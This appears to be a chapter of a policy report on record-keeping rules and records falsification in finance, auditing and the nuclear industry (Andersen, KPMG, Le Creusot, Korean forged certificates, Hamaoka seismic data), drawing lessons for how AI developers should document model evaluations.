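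Each entry identifies the client, the person or algorithm that decided to trade, and the person or algorithm that carried out the decision. It also gives the price, the quantity and every later change, so a supervisor can follow an order from the client's instruction to the final trade.

Comparing files from several firms requires clocks that agree. The EU set limits in 2017 on how far each clock may differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's common time standard:

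| Who | Largest permitted error | Smallest unit recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges that process an order in 1 millisecond or less | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Slower exchanges | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
| High-frequency traders | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Most other computerised trading | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
| Trading by voice | 1 second | 1 second |

The EU replaced the 2017 regulation in 2025 and extended the duty to more kinds of firm, including some that publish trade data.

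In an invented case, a pension fund asks its broker to buy 10,000 shares. The broker's algorithm sends half the order to exchange A and half to exchange B. The supervisor assembles this sequence from four sets of files, with times in milliseconds after 10:15:00:

| Time | Whose record | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 118.200 | Broker | Algorithm sends an order for 5,000 shares at up to €20.02 to each exchange |
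| 120.300 | Exchange A | Fund buys 5,000 at €20.00 from a high-frequency trader |
| 120.580 | Trader | Algorithm cancels its offer to sell 5,000 at €20.00 on exchange B |
| 120.700 | Exchange B | Cancellation takes effect |
| 120.900 | Exchange B | Fund buys 5,000 at €20.02 from another seller |

The fund pays €100 more for the second half and complains that the trader knew its order was coming. The client code links both purchases to the fund, and the algorithm codes show which programs acted. The remaining issue is whether the trader cancelled before or after the trade on exchange A.

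In the records, the cancellation comes 0.28 milliseconds after the trade. Each clock may be wrong by up to 0.1 milliseconds, possibly in opposite directions, so the true gap is between 0.08 and 0.48 milliseconds. The trade therefore came first, which fits a program that reacted to its own sale. If the cancellation had come first, the supervisor would have had reason to look for a leak. With clocks accurate only to a millisecond, the cancellation could have come anywhere from 1.72 milliseconds before the trade to 2.28 milliseconds after it, and the records couldn't settle the complaint.

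The trader would gain little by deleting its record of the cancellation, because exchange B has one too. Medicine factories also keep overlapping records, so that a gap in one can be found by checking another, but here the records belong to separate companies with different interests. An AI developer that runs evaluations on its own computers has no counterparty that keeps a separate record of them.

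The order records don't show why the program cancelled the orders. To find out, the supervisor needs the version that was running that morning. EU rules therefore require firms to record each material change to their trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

### Business messages on personal phones

Rule 17a-4 also requires broker-dealers to keep for three years all communications they send or receive that relate to their "business as such", including internal ones. For decades these were mostly letters and memos, and later email.

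In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's securities business $125 million over messages it hadn't kept. The firm admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020 its staff had often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email. They included managing directors and supervisors responsible for enforcing the rules. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, fined the bank another $75 million the same day.

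Many similar cases followed. The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, an average of about $24 million each. *6 Must-Know Tips for Compliant Texting* (ThinkAdvisor, 2025) gives an industry association's count of over 90 cases and more than $2.2 billion. One action can cover several affiliated firms, so neither case count is an exact count of firms. In 2024 Raymond James agreed to pay $50 million and RBC Capital Markets $45 million (*SEC's Atkins criticizes off-channel comms enforcement*, The Bond Buyer, 2026). In the last large group of cases, in January 2025, penalties ranged from $600,000 to $12 million (Choe and Patrone, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

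Critics objected that the penalties bore no relation to any harm. SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented in a September 2024 case, arguing that firms seemed to have no achievable way to comply. The firm in that case had been working on the problem for at least sixteen years. Other critics compared texts to hallway conversations, which nobody expects a firm to preserve. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, complained of "vastly disproportionate penalties" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026).

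Regulators replied that missing messages hampered their investigations. In the JPMorgan case, the SEC found that the firm had answered subpoenas without searching staff phones, which delayed investigators' access to evidence and sometimes denied it permanently. Gensler also defended the cases by arguing that firms need records to control their own risks.

The reply is convincing about why the duty exists, but much less convincing about the size of the fines. If a firm has lost its messages, nobody can show that they would have revealed a fraud, so a lack of proven harm is only weak evidence in the firm's favour. However, the SEC's later orders usually stated only that the gaps had likely deprived it of evidence, without identifying an investigation that had suffered, which is a weak public justification for penalties of tens of millions of dollars.

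The SEC's case against Arete Wealth Management, a broker-dealer, is a better example. The SEC alleges that some of the firm's representatives sold customers shares in an oil and gas offering that turned out to be a fraud, and used text messages to hide what they were doing. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed one of the fraud theories but let the record-keeping charges go ahead. The judge readily classed texts about customers, investments and fundraising as broker-dealer business. According to Choe and Patrone, the judge also inferred that the representatives knew their texts would not be retained, because they had violated the firm's policy by texting to avoid the firm's review. The case had not gone to trial, so these remain allegations.

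By then the SEC had new leadership and had changed course. It brought no similar group of cases after January 2025. In its enforcement results of April 2026, it said the 95 earlier actions had misallocated resources and identified "no direct investor harm". According to Nicodemus (2026), Uyeda said in March that cases about messages alone were no longer a priority. In May the new chair, Paul Atkins, called the earlier cases "exactly how regulators should not act".

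The rule has not changed. The SEC refused to undo earlier settlements and kept pursuing Arete when it could have dropped the charge. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, fined another broker-dealer $750,000 over such messages in January 2026. *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (Sullivan, 2026) contrasts the two regulators. On 30 November, *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reported that the SEC might soon propose lighter duties for investment advisers, who work under a separate rule.

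The fines seem to have changed behaviour. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* reports that they boosted firms' efforts to comply. But almost every large firm will break a duty to keep every business message, and the regulator then has to choose whom to punish. An AI rule requiring staff to record release decisions and their reasons in one designated place, the day they are made, would capture much of what investigators want from messages and be far easier to follow.

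### Documentation that an outsider can follow

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose on their trades. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, SR 11-7, on managing these models. Under the guidance, documentation should be detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions (OCC, 2011).

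This standard judges a file by whether an unfamiliar reader can understand it, whereas most record-keeping rules list required contents. A bank could complete every field of a template and still fall short if an outsider couldn't work out why the model ignored half the loan data. Supervisors can test this easily by giving the file to a competent person who has never seen the model and asking them to explain it. The standard's weakness is that the guidance didn't specify whether "unfamiliar" meant a specialist from another team or an examiner with no training in statistics.

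The guidance also advised banks to give model developers incentives to document their work, because developers who know their models well may not see the point. Banks were to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired, with a separate entry for any variation that needed its own validation. They were also to record and analyse overrides, the cases in which staff ignored, altered or reversed a model's output. An AI developer makes a similar judgement when it sets aside a result from one of its own evaluations.

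On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, and a Federal Reserve letter lists SR 11-7 among the documents it supersedes. The documentation paragraph in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is now two sentences on why adequate documentation helps. It no longer mentions readers unfamiliar with a model, and the description of the inventory no longer mentions retired models. The new text still treats documenting a model's design as part of validating it.

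Banks also face less pressure to follow the new guidance. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

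## Audit working papers after Enron

An outside accounting firm audits each listed company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Investors see the opinion, which is usually a few pages long. The firm keeps the working papers, which record what staff checked, what they found and how they reached the opinion. Anyone who later doubts the opinion has to review the auditor's own work. The same would be true for an auditor of an AI developer, of the kind Illinois law provides for.

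### The shredding at Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, a Texas energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In October 2001, Andersen learned that the SEC was looking into Enron's accounts. Andersen staff shredded documents and deleted emails on a large scale, and stopped only after the SEC's subpoena arrived in November. Managers had been reminding them to follow the firm's document policy, which was to keep one central file containing only information that supported the firm's work.

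A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of persuading its staff to destroy evidence. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions did not properly require proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies long before that ruling.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a new crime of knowingly destroying, altering, concealing or falsifying a record in order to obstruct a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal agency. The provision, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* (2023), is section 1519 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code and carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. It also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter, so people can commit the crime before any inquiry opens.

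According to Eisner Gorin LLP, a criminal defence firm, prosecutors don't have to show that the lost records mattered to a conviction or that the government suffered harm. This avoids the problem in the SEC's text-message cases, where nobody could show what the missing messages would have revealed.

Section 1519 applies to anyone, not just auditors, so an AI developer's staff could already face charges for deleting evaluation transcripts to frustrate a federal inquiry. But prosecutors must prove intent, and staff who delete transcripts every month to save storage, with no inquiry in mind, don't commit this crime. Preventing such deletions requires a separate duty to keep records.

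The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them. The Act required the board to make firms keep their working papers for at least seven years.

### A file that an experienced outsider can follow

The PCAOB adopted its documentation standard in 2004. The edition that takes effect on 15 December 2026, *AS 1215*, makes only minor changes to two paragraphs.

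Each audit file must contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the team did, when and how thoroughly, along with the results, the evidence and the conclusions. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates of both. The idea of documenting an audit for someone new to it came from the US government's own audit standards, according to an appendix to PCAOB's *AS 1215*.

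The US banking guidance SR 11-7 had a similar test but did not specify how much an unfamiliar reader should know. *AS 1215* defines an experienced auditor as someone with a reasonable understanding of audit work who has studied the company's industry and the accounting issues relevant to it. For a test of a model's virology skills, the equivalent reader would be someone who knows virology and has run such tests, but did not work on that model.

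Auditors rarely check every transaction, so they have to record which items they did check. One of the standard's examples is a sample that starts with invoice 452 and takes every 40th invoice after that. With this record, an outsider can pull invoices 492 and 532 and repeat the check. If the team looked at every payment above $10,000 in one month, it needs to record only that rule and where the payments were listed. Work that carries a higher risk of serious error or involves more judgement needs more documentation, so an estimate of future losses needs a fuller record than a bank balance.

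If someone discovers after an audit file closes that it has no record of a particular test, the auditor must show that the team did the work, using persuasive evidence beyond an oral explanation. If the auditor can't do so, the firm must treat the audit itself as possibly deficient.

Large audits often involve several firms. Before the lead office releases its report, it must obtain the other auditors' significant findings, including anything that contradicts their conclusions. Similarly, a developer that hires outside testers might not hold all the evidence itself.

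A separate SEC rule requires auditors to keep emails and memos connected with the audit if they contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. This is narrower than the duty on broker-dealers to keep every business message.

### Evidence against the conclusion

Andersen's policy was to keep what supported its work. *AS 1215* also requires auditors to keep any information they identify on a significant issue that is inconsistent with their final conclusion, along with a record of what they did about it. They must keep records of disagreements within the team and how the team resolved them. Team members who still disagree with the conclusion should document that.

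In a hypothetical audit, a manufacturer expects to collect all but $2 million of the money its customers owe. A specialist on the audit team examines one struggling customer and puts the likely loss at $6 million. The partner in charge phones the customer's bank, learns of a new loan and accepts the $2 million figure. If the file contains both figures, the specialist's memo and a note of the call, an outsider can judge whether the loan justified accepting the lower figure. If it contained only the partner's conclusion, the outsider would have no reason to question it.

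Under a similar rule, the AI developer in the earlier hypothetical example could still have rejected its 31% result, but it would have had to keep a record of the result and its reasons for rejecting it.

Auditors' duty to keep contrary information is narrower than the duty on laboratories that test medicines, which must keep complete data from every test. Auditors must keep contrary information only if they have "identified" it and it relates to a significant finding, so an auditor who suspects a problem and chooses not to look has nothing to keep. The duty may also discourage people from putting doubts in writing, because a written doubt can embarrass the firm years later. For AI evaluations, it would be safer to require both complete data and a record of staff's reasons and disagreements.

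### Closing the file

Auditors must finish all their testing and supervisors must finish their reviews before the firm releases its report. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the complete file. After that, nobody may delete or discard anything from it. Staff can still add documents, but each addition must show the date, who prepared it and why it was added.

For a report released on 1 March 2027, the dates would be:

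| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Firm releases the report; testing and reviews are already complete |
| 15 March 2027 | File closes |
| 20 April 2027 | A manager adds a missing bank letter, with her name, the date and the reason |
| 1 March 2034 | Seven-year retention period ends |

In 2024 the SEC approved cutting the deadline for completing audit working papers from 45 days to 14. According to the board's notice in the Federal Register (2024), a shorter window leaves less opportunity to alter papers improperly and lets inspections start sooner. The new deadline applied first to firms that audited more than 100 listed companies in 2024, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. Other firms got an extra year, so most of them will first have to meet it in early 2027.

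In the order that Justia (2024) reproduces, the SEC acknowledged that the faster deadline might weigh more heavily on audits of "emerging growth companies", a legal category for newer listed companies with lighter reporting duties. But the SEC agreed with the board that many of these companies are small and simple to audit, which makes the file quicker to assemble.

A closing date for the evidence file would suit AI evaluations well, because developers can count from the model's release. Without a closing date, staff could keep editing the evidence for a safety claim for months, and a reviewer would not know which version of the file supported the decision.

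### Papers created for inspectors

In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, penalised KPMG for giving false documents to its inspectors. The inspectors had been reviewing KPMG's audits of the 2014 accounts of Regenersis, a technology company, and the 2016 accounts of Carillion, a construction and services group that later collapsed.

According to the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022), an independent tribunal found that staff had created several papers and presented them as part of the original audit work. For Carillion, these were minutes of meetings at the end of the audit and a paper on how the team had chosen which construction contracts to test. For Regenersis, it was a paper on goodwill, the part of the price of an acquired business that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. The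 goodwill and contracts papers also recorded work that the team had not done.

The tribunal fined KPMG £20 million, reduced to £14.4 million for self-reporting, co-operation and admissions, and KPMG agreed to pay £3.95 million in costs. Four of the five individuals received fines and lost their membership of the main English accountancy institute for seven to ten years. The fifth, who had followed an instruction to help create false minutes without questioning it, received a severe reprimand. The tribunal found that he had lacked integrity but had not been dishonest.

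The offence was misleading the inspectors about the record. The FRC did not allege before the tribunal that the audits themselves were misconduct or that either company's accounts were wrong.

The case came to light because KPMG found the conduct and reported it. The FRC's *Disciplinary Tribunal Report following sanctions against KPMG LLP and others* (2022) describes three reviews that the firm ran after consulting the regulator, and the tribunal called KPMG's response impressive. This reflects well on KPMG's leadership but is less reassuring about inspections, since the false papers were good enough to hand to trained inspectors. UK auditors also have to close their files and explain later changes, but that helps an inspector only if there is a list of what the file contained on the closing date and the audit team can't edit it.

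Advance notice of an inspection makes this kind of fraud easier. In 2019 KPMG's US firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included altering past audit work after it obtained stolen information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect.

In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred the small audit firm BF Borgers and its owner after finding fabricated documentation and audit failures that affected more than 1,500 filings, according to National Law Review's *Red Flags in Amended Annual Reports*. Many of its clients needed new audits. One client, NEXT-ChemX, filed its 2024 accounts without an audit opinion, and its new auditor did not sign one until September 2026. Accountants can usually redo an audit, however slowly, because the company's invoices and bank statements still exist. A fabricated AI evaluation may be impossible to redo if the developer has retired the model it claimed to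 describe.

### The oversight board in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

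The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent more than four decades in the audit profession. In a June speech (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*), he proposed making audit firms' quality-control systems the main focus of inspections. Inspectors would still read individual files, largely to check how those systems work in practice. He cited Andersen, where by many accounts people sometimes knew the right accounting answer but the firm did not ensure that it prevailed. He also wants inspections to be less predictable, which would make it harder to prepare papers for them.

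Meanwhile, the board voted in September to ease QC 1000, its standard on quality control systems (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), and the eased standard takes effect on 15 December. The 14-day deadline, the seven-year retention period and the duty to keep contrary evidence in *AS 1215* all remain.

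### Defensive paperwork

A common objection to rules like these is that auditors end up writing for the inspector. Two lawyers who advise company boards came close to agreeing after an evening with a PCAOB board member. In National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*, they blame auditors' fear of a bad inspection for the forms, document requests and extra caution that directors face. This is an impression from one event, and it doesn't show that the extra paperwork is useless. The KPMG minutes, however, are a clear case of defensive paperwork, since staff created them to satisfy inspectors.

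Published inspection results offer a partial test. The board's reports separate audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion (Part I.A) from breaches that don't bear directly on the evidence, such as leaving a paper out of the final file (Part I.B). The usual headline rate counts only Part I.A, so a missing form should not affect it.

Inspectors learn what evidence an audit firm had mainly from its file, and the firm can't fill a gap with an oral explanation alone. A test that staff ran but didn't write down can therefore count as missing evidence, so auditors have a good reason to write down more than they would for their own use.

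The headline rate for the four largest firms was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article gives odds of 1 in 14,000 that the last drop was due to chance. It suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, but labels this speculation. Inspectors don't choose audits at random, so a different mix of audits could also have changed the rate.

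Better paperwork could also have lowered the deficiency rate. If a team did the same checks in both years but documented them more fully in the second, inspectors would report fewer deficiencies. Readers can't tell from the published rates whether the audits or the files improved, so the rates neither confirm nor refute the objection.

The objection is strongest against rules that reward thick files. It is weaker against the duties to keep contrary evidence and to date and explain late additions, because an auditor padding a file to look good would not do either voluntarily.

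## Falsified quality records in the nuclear industry

A nuclear regulator that doubts the steel in a running reactor can't easily repeat the original tests, because measuring the steel's toughness means cutting out a piece and breaking it. The regulator therefore has to rely on a file that the manufacturer compiled years earlier. In France, South Korea and Japan, companies put false information in such files, and it went unnoticed for years or even decades.

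### What a component's file contains

The file for a large reactor part starts with a material certificate, which gives the steel's chemical composition and identifies its batch. The manufacturing records come next, including the temperature and duration of each heat treatment, and the test results come after those. The forge makes the part slightly too big and cuts test bars from the surplus. In an impact test, a swinging hammer breaks a notched bar and the machine measures the energy the bar absorbed, in joules, which is low if the steel is brittle.

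The file also lists deviations, which are points where the part or the process departed from the specification. For each one, an engineer decides whether to repair the part, scrap it or accept it as is. Deviations are normal in work of this size, so a file without any would be slightly suspicious.

Once the part is in service, inspectors can use ultrasound to look for cracks, but they can't measure toughness without removing radioactive metal. Operators keep small samples of vessel steel inside the reactor and test them over the years. But those samples come from spots the manufacturer chose at the start, so they can miss a weak zone elsewhere.

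A reactor has backup pumps and backup power but only one pressure vessel, so the safety argument for the vessel is that it won't break. Engineers calculate the worst stress it could face and compare this with the toughness of the steel, which they take from the vessel's quality records. If someone altered the toughness result, the calculation will still look right.

Quality assurance for smaller parts also depends on records. To certify a control cable, testers expose a sample to the radiation, heat and steam of a simulated accident. The test ruins the sample, so the plant installs other lengths of the same cable.

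### Le Creusot

Creusot Forge in Burgundy has made heavy steel parts for reactors since the 1960s, and the French nuclear group Areva bought it in 2006. In 2014 Areva tested a vessel head like the one it had made for Flamanville 3, a reactor then under construction in Normandy, because newer French rules required more proof of quality. The test bars absorbed 52 joules on average, below the required 60. The steel in the middle of the head contained too much carbon, which makes steel brittle.

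This was a manufacturing fault, not a forgery, but it led the French nuclear regulator, ASN, to ask for a review of the forge's work. Areva delivered its first findings in October 2015. According to Nuclear Engineering International, ASN called the review "relatively superficial" because it went back only to 2010, and told Areva to extend it to at least 2004, when the forge made its first parts for Flamanville's reactor type.

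The longer search found what ASN described as "inconsistencies, modifications or omissions" in manufacturing details and test results. For some files, the forge kept an internal version that recorded a problem and gave the customer a version that didn't. People in the industry called these "barred" files because staff had marked them with lines.

Published counts differ because they measure different things. World Nuclear News' *Steam generators the subject of ASN attention* reports that Areva had to review the records of about 400 components dating back to 1965. A report published by Greenpeace (2017) describes all 400 as flawed and places about 50 of them in operating French plants. ASN counted irregularities rather than components. Its count for French reactors in service was 80 in June 2016, 87 by September, and 89 by the time of its *Review of manufacturing files for components produced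 on the Le Creusot sites* (2017). It judged 23 of the 87 to be potentially the most significant and concluded that 21 of those did not compromise safety.

The most serious case was a steam generator in the Fessenheim 2 reactor. In 2008 the forge made the generator's lower shell in a way that did not match the technical file it had submitted to the regulator, ASN, and nobody told ASN about the difference. ASN certified the generator in 2012. The electricity company EDF shut the reactor down on 13 June 2016 for further investigation, and ASN suspended the certificate on 18 July. Nuclear Street's *AREVA Contends Fessenheim Unit 2 Steam Generator Is Sound* (2016) quotes ASN as saying that it would not have issued the certificate if it had known.

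Areva couldn't cut up a shell that was already in a reactor, so it cast and forged a similar part and tested that instead. ASN eventually accepted this evidence in place of the false entry in the file, and Fessenheim 2 restarted in 2018 after a shutdown of nearly two years.

EDF concluded that 79 of the first 80 irregularities had no safety consequences, and foreign regulators, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also saw no safety risk. ASN replied in *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant* that the irregularities revealed "unacceptable practices" whatever their consequences. Both positions are reasonable. Engineers had much more to work with because the forge had kept its internal versions of the records. For Fessenheim, Areva's *Le Creusot quality audit* explains that an internal record showed the departure from the manufacturing code.

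Routine inspections missed the problem for so long because inspectors read the customer's version of the file, which looked complete. Irregularities were also rare. Areva had found them in 85 of the 10,000 reports it had reviewed by July 2016, according to Nuclear Street, so an inspector who read a few dozen reports would probably have seen none.

Areva then reviewed about 6,000 files from 1965 to 2013, but the outside inspection company Apave could not reach an overall conclusion about the forge's work before 2010, as De Clercq reported for Reuters. The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation in December 2016. In September 2017, ASN asked EDF to extend the review to every part forged at the plant and made reactor restarts conditional on the results. In 2018, ASN opened an online channel for reporting suspected fraud.

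The restart condition gave EDF a strong reason to finish the search, since an idle reactor earns nothing. But the search covered old files, and there is much less evidence on whether French manufacturers now falsify fewer new ones. The number of irregularities found can't show this on its own, because it also rises when people search more thoroughly.

### Forged certificates in South Korea

In South Korea, reactor parts needed quality and safety warranties from an outside body, one of 12 international organisations that the government recognised, according to Power Magazine. On 5 November 2012, the government announced that eight suppliers had allegedly forged about 60 of these warranties.

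The forged certificates covered 7,682 parts delivered between 2003 and 2012 to Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), which operated all 23 of South Korea's reactors. KHNP had reported the suppliers to the ministry. Most of the parts were in the reactors Yonggwang 5 and 6, which KHNP shut down to replace the parts. Three other reactors kept running during the work. The parts were not safety-critical, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*.

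A separate case in 2013 was more serious because it involved control cables, which carry signals from systems such as cooling to the control room during an accident. Authorities started investigating in April after a tip-off. Physics Today's *South Korea shuts down reactors for falsified safety certifications* (2013) reported that the cables had received certificates despite failing their safety tests.

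On 28 May 2013, South Korea's Nuclear Safety and Security Commission shut two reactors, Shin Kori 2 and Shin Wolsong 1. It kept Shin Kori 1 offline after maintenance and told KHNP to replace the cables in the newly built Shin Wolsong 2 before it could operate. Yonhap's *S. Korea suspends operation of four nuclear reactors due to fake parts* (2013) reported that the commission saw no immediate threat to the public. Only 13 of the country's 23 reactors were still running as summer approached, and the government warned of power shortages.

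By October prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former chief executive of KHNP and a vice president of its parent company, Kepco. WISE (2013), an anti-nuclear campaign newsletter, reported bribery charges against a former deputy energy minister. It also reported that control cables at Shin Kori 3 and 4, which were still under construction, had failed a new test. The failure delayed the two reactors by 6 to 12 months.

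The government searched the paperwork for every reactor in the country, including five still under construction. World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal* gives the results:

| Reactors | Documents examined | Forged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22,000 | 277 | 1.3% |
| 8 others, 5 of them under construction | 218,000 | 2,010 | 0.9% |
| Total | 240,000 | 2,287 | 0.95% |

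The total explains much of why routine inspection failed. If an inspector had picked 50 of these documents at random and checked each one perfectly, the chance of finding no forgeries would have been about 62%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector would have needed to check about 313 documents. Perfect checking would also have meant contacting the organisation named on each certificate, since a good forgery looks genuine.

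The 100 indictments are a better measure of the scale of the investigation than of the crime, because an indictment isn't a conviction. They may also explain why KHNP's own checks were weak, since a buyer whose senior people are taking money from suppliers has little reason to check with the laboratory.

South Korea changed its nuclear safety law in 2014 so that the commission could inspect suppliers and testing companies directly, and passed a separate law against corruption in the industry. Repeating the 2013 search on newer documents, with the same methods, would show whether the share of forgeries has fallen below the 0.95% baseline since these reforms. The number of prosecutions wouldn't show this because it depends on how hard prosecutors look.

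### Earthquake data at Hamaoka

The Hamaoka case in Japan involved a calculation rather than a component. Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant, shut since 2011, stands on the Pacific coast, where scientists expect a very large earthquake. The company applied in 2014 to restart reactor 4 and in 2015 to restart reactor 3. To get approval, it had to calculate the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) broadly approved the company's figure in September 2023.

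Engineers can't measure a future earthquake, so they simulate it by adding up many small simulated earthquakes along a fault. They use random numbers for details they can't know, and each set of random numbers gives a different wave. Chubu told the NRA that for each scenario it generated 20 waves and used the one closest to their average, which it called the representative wave. This method is sensible and leaves staff no choice about the result.

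Staff actually did something else. Chubu Electric's *Report on Improper Conduct in Setting the Design Basis Ground Motion* (2026), which the company submitted to the government in March, describes two practices. In one, staff picked a set: they generated many sets of 20 waves, perhaps 100 sets, and chose the set whose representative wave they preferred. In the other, they built a set around a wave they had already chosen:

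1. They looked at the representative waves from all the sets and found none suitable.
2. They put every wave into a spreadsheet, perhaps 2,000 of them, and extracted those that stayed within a design curve the company had already drawn up by another method.
3. They plotted these and chose one.
4. They went back to the full collection and picked 19 other waves so that the chosen one came out closest to the average.

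In an invented example, each wave has a single strength score, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The average of 20 waves then has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the method described to the NRA gives a representative wave close to 100. If staff generate 100 sets and pick the lowest, they get about 94. They can go much lower by picking the 20 waves individually. About 134 of the 2,000 waves in those sets would score 85 or less, so staff could choose one at 85 and add 19 others that average 85.

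In all three cases, the reviewer sees 20 waves with one near their average. The hypothetical developer that ran 4,500 attempts and kept 1,500 presents the same problem. Real waves are more complicated than a single score, and by March Chubu had not established how much the selection changed its results.

The company said the pressure came from a review meeting in May 2018, when the NRA asked it to consider a fault near the site and to assume that earthquakes could start 5 km down instead of 8 km, which tends to mean stronger shaking. Staff began building sets after that. CNIC's *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, from a citizens' group critical of nuclear power, infers that they wanted a small wave, which the spreadsheet step makes hard to dispute.

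The number of affected cases rose as investigators got better evidence:

| Source | Finding, out of 225 cases |
|---|---|
| Chubu, March 2026, from documents | Picked a set in at least 105 and built one in at least 3; 77 unclear |
| Chubu, from staff interviews in December 2025 | Built a set in 80 |
| Committee of outside lawyers, September 2026 | Improper practice in at least 208 |

The lawyers also counted false explanations and concealment, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), so their total isn't directly comparable. But the difference between 3 cases in the documents and 80 in the interviews is large. The reports from Chubu's contractor left out the waves that staff hadn't selected. Staff had instructed the contractor in meetings and emails, without a detailed written specification, and had not recorded why they chose each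 wave. The company's quality system required a written plan for this work, but nobody had written one.

From August 2018 onwards, staff in the department pointed out that the documents for the NRA did not describe the company's actual practice, but the company left them unchanged. Senior management also dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The outside lawyers concluded that some departments had felt pressured by management over delays to the restart.

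### From the tip-off to the admission

In February 2025 someone outside the company reported it to the NRA through a legal whistleblower channel. The NRA contacted Chubu in May. After the first meeting, Chubu staff told the company's president that they could answer the NRA's questions on technical grounds. Two more meetings followed. At the fourth, on 30 October, the NRA asked to see the originals of the contractor's reports and of Chubu's instructions to the contractor.

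Within four weeks, the department told the company's compliance office that one of the reports showed staff picking sets and that the department had no reasonable explanation for this. Chubu admitted this to the NRA on 18 December, seven weeks after the request for originals and ten months after the tip-off. It made the matter public on 5 January 2026.

The NRA then inspected Chubu Electric's headquarters. Staff had sometimes chosen from nearly 30,000 data points, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRA also found that the company had overwritten data after the inquiry began. "We suspect there was a cover-up," the NRA's chairman said, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). An audit trail stored where the department couldn't access it would have preserved the old values.

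The earlier review meetings, held from 2015 to 2023, did not catch any of this. Reviewers discussed the results Chubu presented without seeing the waves it had rejected. Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, suggests in The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) that the subject was so specialised that the company's own oversight may have failed too.

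### Japan's response

The NRA scrapped its screening of the plant in January 2026 and discussed revoking the plant's permit. In September Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew both applications. The NRA said this was the first time misconduct had led to a withdrawal. In October a court in Shizuoka dismissed a residents' lawsuit to stop the plant from operating, because a restart was no longer in prospect. But the judge wrote that Chubu had in effect obtained the NRA's assessment by fraud, and made the company pay half the costs, as Jiji Press reported.

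On 26 November Chubu submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister. It contains 36 measures, and an outside committee will monitor whether the company carries them out, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Chubu Electric Submits Business Improvement Plan* (2026). The company disciplined 13 people and asked one former head of the department to return half of two years' pay. The plan is days old, so there is no evidence yet on whether it works.

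Chubu has also checked the rest of its application. By March it had compared about 44,000 pages of material for reactor 4, excluding the earthquake calculations, with the supporting documents and found no similar problems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the groups that wrote the material did the comparison, and a second check by other groups was unfinished. Comparing two documents also can't reveal a result that appears in neither, and Chubu accepts that the search would miss some kinds of misconduct.

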